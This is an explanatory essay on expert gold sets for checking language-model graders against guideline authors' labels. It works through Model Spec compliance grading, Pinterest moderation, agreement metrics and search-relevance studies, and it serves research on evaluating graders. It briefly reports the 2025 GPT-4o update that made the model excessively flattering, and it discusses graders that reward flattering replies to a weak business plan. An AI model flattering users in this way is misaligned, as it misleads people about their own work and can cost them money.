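# Expert gold sets: using the labels of guideline authors to check model graders

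## What an expert gold set is and how it is used

An expert gold set is a collection of cases that experts have labelled by applying a written standard. Other labellers, human or machine, then label the same cases and are scored on how well their labels match the experts' labels. Online platforms use gold sets to check their content moderators. AI developers use them to check the language models that judge other models' answers.

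The need for expert gold sets comes from scale. A company that trains an AI assistant usually writes down what counts as a good answer in a document called a guideline (content moderators call it a policy). One public example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it intended the document to guide people who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that turns judgements of answers into a reward.

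Suppose raters following such a guideline should reward answers that serve the user's informed interest, meaning what the user would want if they knew the relevant facts. People cannot read millions of answers, so a language model grades them using the guideline. If that model rewards something like good manners instead, training will produce a polite assistant. The grades will be high throughout and won't reveal the error, so someone has to check the grader against what the guideline's authors meant.

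Publishing a guideline does not ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published guidelines, recounts an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, which the Model Spec already discouraged. The cause was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, not a grader's misreading, but a grader that misread a guideline would create the same kind of mismatch between the training signal and the guideline. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* lists grading outputs against a guideline at scale among the unsolved problems for developers who want to show that their models comply.

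### A weak business plan

In an invented case, a user pastes in a small-business plan with no cost estimate and no sign that anyone would buy the product. The user has worked on it for months and asks to hear that it is great. The assistant replies that the plan is brilliant and the user should go ahead.

The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which says that when users ask for a critique of their ideas or work, the assistant should give constructive feedback and behave like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

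The assistant's reply appears to violate the 2025 clause, but the case is somewhat less clear because the clause concerns users who ask for a critique, and this user asked for praise. The section is also a default that users can override, though only by explicit instruction, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. It is unclear whether "tell me it's great" is also such an instruction.

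Now suppose the reply praises the plan for three paragraphs and mentions the missing costs only in its last line. The Model Spec has a similar example, in which a user wants an opinion on a haiku with the wrong syllable count. Both sample answers are warm, but only the compliant one mentions the syllable count. By that precedent, a last-line mention might be enough. But the user could lose their savings on a bad plan, a risk that the haiku doesn't carry. Someone has to decide whether the reply complies, and their recorded decision is a label.

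### Who does the labelling

An item is one case to be labelled: here, the user's message together with the assistant's reply. Four kinds of labeller might judge it.

A guideline author is the person, or often the group, that wrote the guideline or has formal authority to say what it means. At OpenAI, for example, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed text, and stakeholders from several departments approve the final wording. A subject-matter expert is a specialist trained to apply the guideline who may not have written any of it. A crowd rater is a non-specialist paid to label many items quickly. A model grader is a language model that reads the guideline and labels items in place of a human rater.

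*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a pyramid of labellers at the image-sharing platform. At the top, policy experts write the rules and have the last word on their meaning. Below them, subject-matter experts produce the gold labels. Experienced reviewers oversee the base, where large teams of moderators produce cheaper, less reliable labels. The subject-matter experts usually did not write the guideline themselves, so the gold set's quality is limited by how well they understand what the policy experts meant.

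*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) describes the basic form of a model grader, in which a model receives a prompt containing a written guideline and the text to classify. OpenAI's grader for compliance with the Model Spec is more elaborate. GPT-5 Thinking receives the whole Spec, a conversation ending in the reply under test, and a short note on what compliance means in that scenario (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied on 72% of the suite's 596 prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. These percentages are meaningful only to the extent that the grader applies the Spec as its authors would.

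A reference standard is whatever a comparison treats as the correct answer, even if it contains errors. A gold set is a reference standard made of expert labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates how much rule-breaking content users see. Before launch, a model and its prompt must reach a minimum quality on a gold set from subject-matter experts. Pinterest also compares the model's measurements with the majority vote of three human reviewers, which is a reference standard but not a gold set, and can be wrong.

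### Two things a gold set is not

Training data can look the same as a gold set, with a label attached to every case, but the two are used differently. Developers train a model on training data to change what it does, and they need a lot of it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), for example, mentions classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled samples. Developers hold a gold set back to test the model on cases whose answers it has not been given, because a grader that has been given the answers can score well by repeating them. For this reason, the examples in the Model Spec, which its authors marked as compliant or violating, are unsuitable for testing a grader that has the Spec in its prompt.

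The gold set can also leak into a grader's prompt more slowly, through repeated editing. Tian and colleagues describe engineers who edit the prompt, score the grader on the gold set, and edit again until it reaches a required score. After enough rounds, the prompt will suit those items better than new ones. Pinterest adds new items with each release of its gold set and scores its grader on the newest ones separately. It does this to catch changes in what users post, but new items would also expose an overfitted prompt.

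A gold set also resembles an answer key to factual questions, but a gold label is right if it follows from the guideline, whereas an answer on a chemistry test is right because of how chemicals behave, regardless of the syllabus. When Pinterest changes a rule, its experts relabel the existing gold set under the new wording, and some items move from violation to non-violation or back even though the images are the same. OpenAI similarly says in its account of the Model Spec that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but that much of model behaviour involves value judgements with no single answer everyone would accept.

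A gold label can therefore be well informed and still be an unfair test of a grader. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models can build AI agents, checks for this by having a model break the guideline into single rules, each backed by a verbatim quotation. A judge model then sees the rules, the facts of a case and the gold label, and decides whether the label follows. To test whether the label depends on the relevant rules, the benchmark's developers remove them and see whether it stops following, then remove the same number of random rules as a control. In a task on compliance, the labels came from an existing dataset whose definitions were broader than the guideline's, so a grader that applied the guideline faithfully would lose marks. The developers acknowledge a weakness in the check, which is that the judge sees the label before ruling on it and can find reasons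 to accept an ambiguous one.

### OpenAI's 2023 loop

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early public description of the method. It dealt with posts on online platforms, but the procedure isn't specific to posts and can also be applied to the business plan.

The experts who wrote a guideline pick a small number of examples and label them. For instance, they might take thirty replies to users with weak plans and mark each one as a violation or not. GPT-4 then reads the guideline and labels the same replies without seeing the experts' labels, because agreement would be meaningless if it had seen them.

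Next the experts review the items that they and the model labeled differently, and ask the model to explain its labels. Suppose GPT-4 has passed every reply that mentions the missing costs anywhere, even in the last line, while the experts have marked several of those replies as violations. Its explanation is that the replies did contain criticism. This is a fair reading, because the clause doesn't specify how prominent criticism must be. So the experts add a sentence requiring any flaw that could make the plan fail to come before the praise. The model labels the set again under the new wording, and the experts repeat the cycle until they are satisfied.

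The experts are mainly testing their own guideline. Willner and Chakrabarti give the example of a hate-speech guideline that does not define which groups it protects, so a model may overlook gender or extend protection to hobbyists. Human moderators would probably fill such a gap with common sense, each in a slightly different way, and the experts might not hear of it for months. OpenAI claimed that the loop cut the time for developing a guideline from months to hours. Once the wording is settled, GPT-4 can label content in bulk, and its labels can optionally be used to train a much smaller model.

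OpenAI warned that GPT-4's judgements could carry biases from its training and that humans should keep monitoring them. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reported that, in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 labelled content about as well as lightly trained moderators, but well-trained ones beat it in every area tested. Models have improved enormously since, but OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) still has domain experts build a "golden set" and regularly audit the model graders that rely on it.

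The 2023 description recommends clarifying the guideline when there is a discrepancy. This assumes that the experts' label was right and that their view of the case doesn't change while they work, though it often does. Guo and Wolfe allow for other causes of a discrepancy. Their team wrote hypothetical replies to each prompt, had people label them, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts. Where the two differed, a reviewer decided whether the fault lay in the note on what compliance means, the grader's reading of that note, or the human label.

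### Scoring a grader on 200 items

The same labels can also produce a score. Suppose the authors label 200 replies to users who want praise, and mark 60 as violations. The grader flags 50 of those 60, and also 20 of the 140 the authors consider acceptable.

| | Grader: violation | Grader: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors: violation | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Authors: no violation | 20 | 120 | 140 |
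| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Agreement is the share of items that the grader and the authors labeled the same way, here (50 + 120) / 200, or 85%. It is the easiest figure to understand but also the most likely to mislead. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with the authors on 140 of the 200 items, or 70%, while missing every violation.

Recall is the share of the violations labeled by the guideline authors that the grader also flagged, here 50 of 60, or 83%. The 10 it missed are flattering replies that training would keep rewarding. Precision is the share of the grader's flags that the authors agreed with, here 50 of 70, or 71%. The other 20 flags fell on acceptable replies, perhaps tactful ones, which training would discourage.

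Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. In the gold set, they make up 30% of items. Suppose only one reply in 50 is a violation in real use, and the grader catches violations and wrongly flags other replies at the same rates as before. Out of 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag about 167 and wrongly flag 1,400, for a precision of about 11%.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for luck. The formula, which Tian and colleagues use to compare labellers with one another, is

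κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. The authors mark 30% of the items as violations and the grader flags 35%. If the grader handed out its flags at random, both would choose "violation" on 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5% of items and "no violation" on 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5%, so p_e is 0.56. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.66. The grader has covered about two-thirds of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The grader that never flags anything scores exactly 0.

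Agreement and kappa would be the same if the guideline authors and the grader swapped places in the table, because neither depends on which of them is right. Recall and precision do, because they treat the authors' judgements as the truth. Tian and colleagues distinguish agreement from correctness because labellers who agree closely with each other but poorly with the gold set probably share a misunderstanding, and need different treatment from labellers who are merely inconsistent.

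A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between graders. On Pinterest's gold set for adult content, GPT-5 with one prompt was only 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a single non-expert reviewer, but its recall was 13.5 points higher and it wrongly flagged acceptable content 16.5 points more often. The scoring rule matters as much. When OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which label content under whatever guideline they receive, it gave them several guidelines at once and counted an item as correct only if the model matched the gold labels under all of them. The best system in the comparison, an internal one, scored 52.2%. A grader that was right 85% of the time on each of four guidelines, with independent errors, would get about the same score.

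All of these figures would change somewhat with a different 200 items, and they can also change with the same 200 if the authors revise their labels. For example, the authors might reread the 20 replies that only the grader flagged and conclude that it was right about five, because the praise did bury the problem. There would then be 65 violations, of which the grader caught 55. With no change to the grader, agreement would rise to 87.5%, precision to 79% and kappa to 0.72.

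## Whether a guideline's author decides what it means

Scoring a grader against the labels of a guideline's authors makes sense only if those labels are the right thing to compare it with. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. Someone is entitled to set the standard.
2. The text leaves some cases open.
3. The author knows what they intended in those cases.
4. The author's label reports that intention reliably.

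If all four are true, the author's label on an open case is correct, and a different label from a rater or model grader is a mistake.

### Who is entitled to set the standard

Some labelling projects have no standard for anyone to set. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of annotation (labelling data). Annotators give their own judgement in descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief written down in guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while an engineer whose model must enforce a platform's content policy needs prescriptive ones.

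Suppose 12 of 20 annotators call a post hateful and eight do not. In a descriptive project, that split is the finding, and the eight are not wrong for being outnumbered. In a prescriptive project, the same split means that some annotators misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate, and the organisers need to find out which. The argument for the author's label therefore holds only for prescriptive annotation, because a descriptive project asks annotators for their own views, and the person who wrote the question has no authority over those.

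Röttger and colleagues also had 60 annotators, split randomly into three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Asking people to apply a standard raised agreement only when the standard was explained in detail. But the experiment measured only agreement, and annotators who misread the guidelines in the same way would also have agreed.

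Grading answers against the Model Spec is prescriptive. OpenAI decides how its assistant should treat people with weak business plans, and the grader's job is to apply that decision. A guideline's author is "entitled" only in this sense, and can still write a bad rule.

Some guidelines are partly prescriptive and partly descriptive. A clause against insulting users is prescriptive, but whether a particular remark would insult people is a factual question, and the author's opinion on it has no special weight. Asking some users would give better evidence.

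### The pluralist objection

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the idea that each item has one correct label. They argue that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to consensus, and that disagreement between annotators is useful information about an unclear sentence or category. In their experience, detailed guidelines remove the disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators make choices they don't believe in. They cite a project whose guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. For a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital, the correct label under those guidelines was that she was located in the capital.

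Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a similar case more cautiously. Plank separates errors, such as slips of attention, from variation that arises when more than one label is plausible, and objects to gold labels that erase both. Applied to an AI guideline, the objection is that using the author's label as gold treats one company's view of a contested question of values, such as how much candour to trade for kindness, as the truth.

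The reply is that a gold set tests whether a grader follows a guideline, not whether the guideline is right. The Lewinsky label describes Lewinsky's location poorly, but it applies a poor rule faithfully. A grader that produced this label would be working correctly, and whoever wrote the rule would be responsible for the poor result.

This answers the objection, but a company that reports 95% agreement with its own authors has not shown whether its guideline treats users well. Counting every disagreement as an error also discards evidence that sensible people object to one of its rules. The company could keep that evidence by storing each rater's label separately, as Plank urges for datasets in general, and reading the items where raters understood the rule but objected to the result.

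Where nobody is entitled to set the standard, forcing one gold label onto each item can also lead to the wrong choice of grader. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters select every label they find reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method, which makes each rater pick one label and then combines the picks, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable labels. People hold different and defensible views of what is toxic, so the result is relevant to descriptive tasks, but less so where a company has already decided which view its raters should apply.

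### Cases the wording leaves open

Röttger and colleagues accept that no guideline can give a clear judgement on every possible item. The gaps may be large. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open-weight models judged whether real chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the replies. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented on more than 85% of them.

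That probably overstates how open to interpretation the rules are. The models were small by current standards, and one dissenter out of five counted as a lack of consensus. Many of the rules also had little to do with the conversations. For example, it is hard to say whether help with a cover letter indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, and a better-written rule might not apply to that conversation at all.

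Some of the disagreement came from different ways of reading the rules. He and colleagues borrow two of these from law. A narrow reading (textualism) keeps to a rule's words, and a broad reading (purposivism) follows its purpose. Without instructions on which to use, all five models leaned towards broad readings, but by different amounts and not on every rule. The models usually disagreed less when the researchers told them which way to read. A guideline author can therefore resolve some disagreements without changing the rules, by telling graders how to read them.

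Where the wording does settle a case, the author's label has no special standing under this argument. Courts face a similar question when a government agency interprets its own regulation. In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court kept the practice of accepting such interpretations, but only if they are reasonable and the regulation is "genuinely ambiguous", according to SCOTUSblog's *Kisor v. Wilkie* page. By the same reasoning, if a guideline plainly forbids something and its author labels an example of it as acceptable, a grader that flags the example is right, and the author should correct the label or amend the guideline.

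### What the author knew

An author who remembers arguing over a case knows what they meant by the rule, but most items in a gold set are cases nobody had thought of until they turned up. Often, as with the Model Spec, a guideline also has more than one author. Legislators, as He and colleagues point out, sometimes agree on vague wording because each can read a preferred meaning into it. A vague clause in an AI guideline may likewise hide two intentions, and its authors may have conflicting values. Judges can consult records of legislative debates, but He and colleagues found nothing comparable in the way developers write constitutions for AI.

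The argument still holds if the author labels a new case by deciding it, not by remembering what was meant. A lawyer called the Topic Authority plays a similar role in legal search, deciding which documents are relevant. This version drops the premise about what the author knows and relies a second time on the author's right to decide. But a new decision was not in the guideline the grader was given, so the grader could not have applied it.

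The Supreme Court's conditions for accepting an agency's interpretation carry over quite well:

- It must be the agency's official position and not "an ad hoc statement", as the Federalist Society puts it in a summary of the case. For a gold set, this means a label that the guideline's owners stand behind, and not one drafter's first reaction.
- It must draw on the agency's expertise. An author who wrote the clause on flattery may have no useful view on medical advice.
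- It must reflect "fair and considered judgment", and not a position the agency took because it was convenient in a lawsuit. The equivalent here is an author who sees the grader's verdict first and accepts it because that raises the score.
- It must not cause "unfair surprise" to the people the regulation covers.

The last condition needs some adjusting, because a label that couldn't be predicted from the guideline makes the measurement misleading rather than being unfair to the grader. The score drops, and engineers look for a fault in the grader when the actual problem is a sentence missing from the guideline.

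Authors who have settled on what a guideline means can still give wrong labels, because they get tired and click the wrong button. Having them label some items twice, without seeing their first answers, would show how often that happens.

### The case for the words

A stronger objection to using the author's label is that almost everyone else has only the text. Raters and graders apply it, and users rely on the published version to know what to expect. If the gold label depends on something the author never wrote down, a reader who follows the text faithfully is marked wrong.

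In December 2021 a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited Pied Piper cartoon in which a piper drives rats out of the city of Knin and they disappear into a tractor. The rats stood for ethnic Serbs, many of whom had fled the area in 1995, some of them on tractors. Users reported the post 397 times. Meta's policy banned comparing ethnic groups to vermin, but the cartoon never named Serbs, and all of the about 40 Croatian-speaking reviewers who judged it found no violation. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, explained in its *Knin cartoon* decision that Meta instructs reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent.

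After the Board took up the case, Meta's policy team reviewed the post and removed it. The team first held that the post broke the spirit of the policy but not its letter. While writing its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the post also broke the letter of the policy, and that every earlier review had been wrong.

All 40 reviewers had followed their instructions, and for a while the policy team had read the policy the same way. On a gold set, all 40 would still have scored zero on this item, and the obvious response would have been to retrain them. The Board agreed with Meta's final reading because nothing in the policy required a group to be named, but it also found the wording unclear and told Meta to state that implicit references count. The case also shows that agreement is a poor test of whether a text is clear, since all 40 reviewers reached the conclusion that Meta later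 called a mistake.

Meta partly addresses this problem by making a "spirit of the policy" decision when the published rationale shows that a policy is meant to cover a situation its detailed rules miss. Because the intention is in writing, a reviewer or a model can find it. Writing down borderline cases also helps. Willner and Chakrabarti advise authors to describe, for each category, both the content it includes and similar content it excludes, because language models lack an intuitive understanding of human norms.

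### The Defensibility Index

If the words are what everyone has, one could drop the author's label and check each decision against the rules directly. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tried this on more than 193,000 moderation decisions that a model made about Reddit content, none of which Reddit enforced. A second language model, the auditor, receives the post, the rules, earlier decisions from the same community and the proposed decision to remove or approve. It does not choose between removing and approving. It checks whether the proposed decision follows from the rules and precedents without any added premise, and assigns one of three levels:

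- **L1, robustly defensible:** a rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- **L2, plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- **L3, indefensible:** no rule authorises the decision, or the post complies with the rule cited against it, or the reasoning uses concepts that are not in the rules.

The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions at L1 or L2. The Ambiguity Index is the share of cases where the auditor finds that the rules would support the opposite decision.

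On a random sample of 26,902 decisions, the model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 45.7% against human moderators' labels, but a Defensibility Index of 92.3%. When the model approved posts that the moderators had removed, the auditor judged about 80% of the approvals defensible. O'Herlihy and Català use the term "Agreement Trap" for the way scoring by agreement penalizes a model for decisions that the rules allow. The auditor also judged about 6% of decisions indefensible even though the model and the moderators agreed on them.

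These figures do not show that the moderators were wrong. O'Herlihy and Català attribute part of the gap to moderators enforcing unwritten norms, and moderators may have written the rules they apply. Those of r/AskReddit have refined its rules for more than a decade. When such a moderator removes a post that the written rules permit, the removal may show the rules' purpose better than their text does. The 6% could also include rules so obvious that nobody wrote them down.

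O'Herlihy and Català showed how much the index depends on the quality of the rules by auditing the same 37,286 r/AskReddit decisions against three versions of those rules.

| Rules shown to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles with short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Removing nearly all the detail from the rules lowered the Defensibility Index by less than one point, because almost any decision is defensible under vague rules. The Ambiguity Index does respond to vagueness, but it also counts some plain mistakes as ambiguity, because when a decision is indefensible, the rules usually support the opposite one.

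Neither figure would reveal that a clear rule requires the wrong thing. If a guideline required only that feedback mention at least one flaw, a reply that praised a hopeless business plan and corrected a typo would comply at L1, and the Ambiguity Index would be low. The Defensibility Index also cannot detect a grader that always applies the more lenient of two defensible readings. Such a grader would get full marks while training the assistant to flatter.

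The auditor may also be unreliable. People checked its judgements on only 30 cases, where 121 respondents' ratings correlated with the auditor's at 0.66. In one analysis, the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both made the decisions and audited them. O'Herlihy and Català argue that an auditor biased towards the model that made the decisions would have produced a low index, but such a bias would raise the index. The experiment with three versions of the rules is better evidence that the auditor can be trusted, because it shows that the auditor responds to what the rules contain. The index is most useful alongside an author's labels, to find labels that the guideline's text does not support.

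### Authors and experts are not the same people

The assumption so far has been that the author does the labelling. At Pinterest, policy experts wrote the rules, but subject-matter experts do the labelling and settle conflicts between labels. Tian and colleagues call a label trustworthy if it reflects the intent of the written policy, so a subject-matter expert's label is evidence of what the policy experts intended. It is good evidence if the subject-matter expert has learned from the policy experts how they would decide, but the subject-matter expert may have misunderstood them.

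Pinterest's pyramid ranks labellers by how far the company trusts their labels. It is less informative about who will notice a gap in the rules, and a moderator who sees thousands of images a month may well find one before the person who wrote them does.

Specialist knowledge can also lead an expert to read more into a text than it says. Aroyo and Welty had medical experts and crowd raters mark which relations a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence mentioned the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as stating that one causes the other, because they knew this was true, but the crowd raters read more literally and did not. An investor who labels replies about business plans might similarly mark down bad financial advice when the guideline only concerns flattery.

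Policy experts can check for both problems by labelling a random sample of the gold set themselves, without seeing the existing labels. If their time is short, they should focus on the cases the policy's wording doesn't settle, since a careful expert can find the answer to the others in the text. Pinterest also ties each label to a fixed version of the policy, so anyone who disputes a label can at least look up the wording the expert applied.

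### The business plan again

Suppose the grader passes the reply that mentions the missing costs only in its last line, but the authors mark it as a violation. The authors are entitled to set the standard, but the guideline's wording doesn't settle this case. The Model Spec's haiku example even supports the grader's verdict. An auditor working only from the text would probably find both verdicts defensible.

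Suppose also that the authors wrote the clause to keep users from getting a false idea of their own work. That purpose covers this reply even if nobody had imagined it. But the label depends on whether readers miss a warning in the last line, and the authors don't know that any better than anyone else. They could show the reply to fifty people and ask what is wrong with the plan. If nearly everyone mentions the costs, the authors should change their label.

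If most readers miss the warning, the label stands, and the grader is rewarding replies that the authors wanted to discourage, even though it hasn't misread the guideline. A gold set can record both facts if the authors note next to each label whether the wording supports it. In the earlier example of 200 replies, the grader caught 50 of the authors' 60 violations. Suppose that six of the ten it missed were last-line warnings, which nothing in the text rules out, and that the wording supports the authors' labels on the other 54 violations. Recall is 83% against all 60 violations and 93% against those 54. The lower figure is the one to use for predicting what training will reward, and the higher one better measures how well the grader reads the guideline. Engineers who saw only the 83% might keep editing the grader's prompt until it caught the six, but every human rater and user would still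 have a guideline that doesn't rule out last-line warnings.

The authors fill the gap with the sentence from the 2023 example, which requires any flaw that could make the plan fail to come before the praise. A new reply then opens with "You've clearly put a lot of work into this" and goes straight on to the missing costs. The grader flags it because the praise came first, but the authors find it perfectly good and label it acceptable. This time the wording leaves no room for interpretation, and the authors did not write what they intended. Until they amend the sentence, the grader's verdict is correct and the gold label should change.

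## How far the labels of authors and experts differ from those of other raters

Expert labels cost more than other labels, so they are worth buying only if cheaper raters would label the items differently enough to change what people conclude about a grader. Web search researchers have the longest record of comparing expert labels with others, because they have argued for decades about who should judge search results.

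### Search topics and the people who wrote them

To compare search engines, researchers write topics, each with a query and often a sentence on what the searcher wants. People then judge how relevant each page the engines return is to its topic. The person who wrote a topic is much like a guideline author, since relevance depends on what that person wanted to know.

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three classes of judge in *Relevance assessment*. "Gold" judges had written the topics and knew the task, "silver" judges knew the task but had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges neither wrote the topics nor knew the task. Agreement between the three classes was low. The search engines' scores and rankings also shifted by small but consistent amounts depending on whose labels the researchers used. Bailey and colleagues preferred the topic writers as judges and doubted that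 bronze judges could replace them.

In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues could look more closely at the disagreements because seven of them had written the 50 topics themselves. One topic, for example, asked for details of Google's firing of the researcher Timnit Gebru. The seven graded 10,333 pages as highly relevant, relevant or nonrelevant. A student at Waseda University in Japan and a professional labeller from a Chinese vendor also graded each page, using the author's description of the topic.

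| | Topic authors | Professional labellers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages graded relevant or highly relevant | 31% | 36% | 46% |
| Average time per page | 26 seconds | 41 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Weighted kappa with the authors | – | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Pairs of search systems in a different order than under the authors' labels | – | 20 of 153 | 39 of 153 |

Weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-step disagreement, such as highly relevant versus nonrelevant, more heavily than a one-step disagreement. The kappas, the counts of system pairs and the authors' average time cover only the 25 topics for which all three groups saw the pages in the same order. The other two average times cover all 50 topics. The last row uses nDCG, a standard measure of search quality.

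The kappa between the students and the professionals was 0.46, so the authors agreed with each group about as much as the two groups agreed with each other. None of the differences in kappa was statistically significant. The choice between students and professionals mattered more, because the students' labels reversed twice as many pairs of systems as the professionals' did. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the professionals were more experienced and had a reputation to protect, which would also explain why they spent longest on each page.

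The authors then rechecked 218 pages that they had graded nonrelevant but that both other raters had graded relevant, with at least one rating them highly relevant. They decided that almost half of these pages were relevant after all, though knowing that others had disagreed may have made them readier to change their labels. About 100 mistakes among the 3,537 pages that they had graded nonrelevant on these topics is an error rate of only about 3%, but the check could not catch mistakes that another rater shared. An author's label is therefore usually right, but when two careful outsiders both contradict it, it is about as likely to be wrong as right. A company that finds such an item in its gold set should check the label before concluding that the model grader is wrong.

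### Stable rankings and unstable scores

In 2000 the search researcher Ellen Voorhees found that assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant, but that search systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever assessor's labels were used. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a newer collection in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. Eight search researchers regraded pages for 43 queries, with two researchers per query, without seeing the original grades. Neither they nor the original assessors had written the queries, which came from Bing's logs, so each original grade, used here as the reference, is one trained assessor's guess at what an unknown person wanted.

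Agreement was worse than in the older studies. Cohen's kappa between original and new labels ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 on the four-grade scale, and from 0.28 to 0.31 after the researchers merged the grades into two. Many queries were ambiguous. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to the phrase or to the film. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both new assessors wanted a distance or a travel time, but only one gave any credit to a page that said the airport was near Paris without giving either.

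The systems' rankings still changed little under the new labels. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was between 0.88 and 0.90, so only about one pair of systems in 20 changed places. The systems' scores were less stable and generally fell.

Errors in the reference labels can leave the ranking of two graders unchanged, but they can reverse it if the worse grader makes the same errors. Suppose grader A labels 90 of 100 items correctly and grader B labels 80 correctly, but the reference comes from crowd raters who got 10 items wrong. If the crowd's mistakes are unrelated to the graders' mistakes, A will match the crowd on about 82 items and B on about 74. Both scores are too low, but A still ranks first. Suppose instead that the crowd and B both let polite flattery pass, so that B makes all 10 of the crowd's mistakes, while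 A gets those items right. B then matches the crowd on 90 items and A on only 80, so B ranks first despite being less accurate.

Something like this may have happened to part of the ranking in the 2025 experiment. Search systems that used a language model, or had learned from one, changed rank more than others under the new labels, and often fell. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have reused the 2019 collection so often that their systems now fit the opinions of its original assessors. They also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, and the assessors reached an nDCG of 0.81 against the original labels. The best systems were already at 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would be predicting the original assessors' labels better than another qualified person can, which may not make it better at search.

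Non-expert labels may be good enough for finding out which of two very different grader prompts is better, because the comparison cancels out some of the errors in the labels. They are a poor basis for saying that a grader catches 83% of violations, because those errors affect that figure directly.

### Definitive marks in English exams

Exam boards in England continuously make a similar comparison. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by the exams regulator Ofqual, senior examiners choose some real answers before marking begins and give each a "definitive" mark. The board then mixes these answers, called seeds, into each examiner's work, typically at a rate of about 5%. Examiners do not know which answers are seeds and cannot see the definitive marks. Senior examiners have authority over the marking standard, so their marks are more like a guideline author's labels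 than those of a specialist who only applies the standard.

Dickens reported in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* that nearly half of pupils did not get the definitive grade on a particular English literature exam paper. The differences in marks may be small, because each grade covers a range of marks and a single mark can change the grade of a pupil near a boundary. Dickens names the design of the tests as a cause alongside inconsistent marking. The figure also applies to only one paper, while a pupil's final grade may combine several.

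An ordinary examiner is not always at fault when their mark differs from the definitive one. The principal examiner may set the definitive mark alone or after talking to colleagues, as *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* explains, and another principal examiner might have set a different one. Trained people in other fields, such as psychiatrists making diagnoses, can also agree poorly. Seeding does not seem to remove these disagreements. *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that consistency was stable between 2013 and 2017 and, on six-mark questions, was similar to that in other countries.

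### Researchers and hired labellers at OpenAI

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an early OpenAI paper on training language models from human judgements, compared hired labellers with the researchers at choosing the better of two summaries. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. By this measure, the researchers' labels had no advantage over those of careful hired labellers, although OpenAI had screened and trained the labellers it hired. A mismatch with one researcher is also weak evidence that a label is wrong, since a second researcher would have disagreed with the first about as often.

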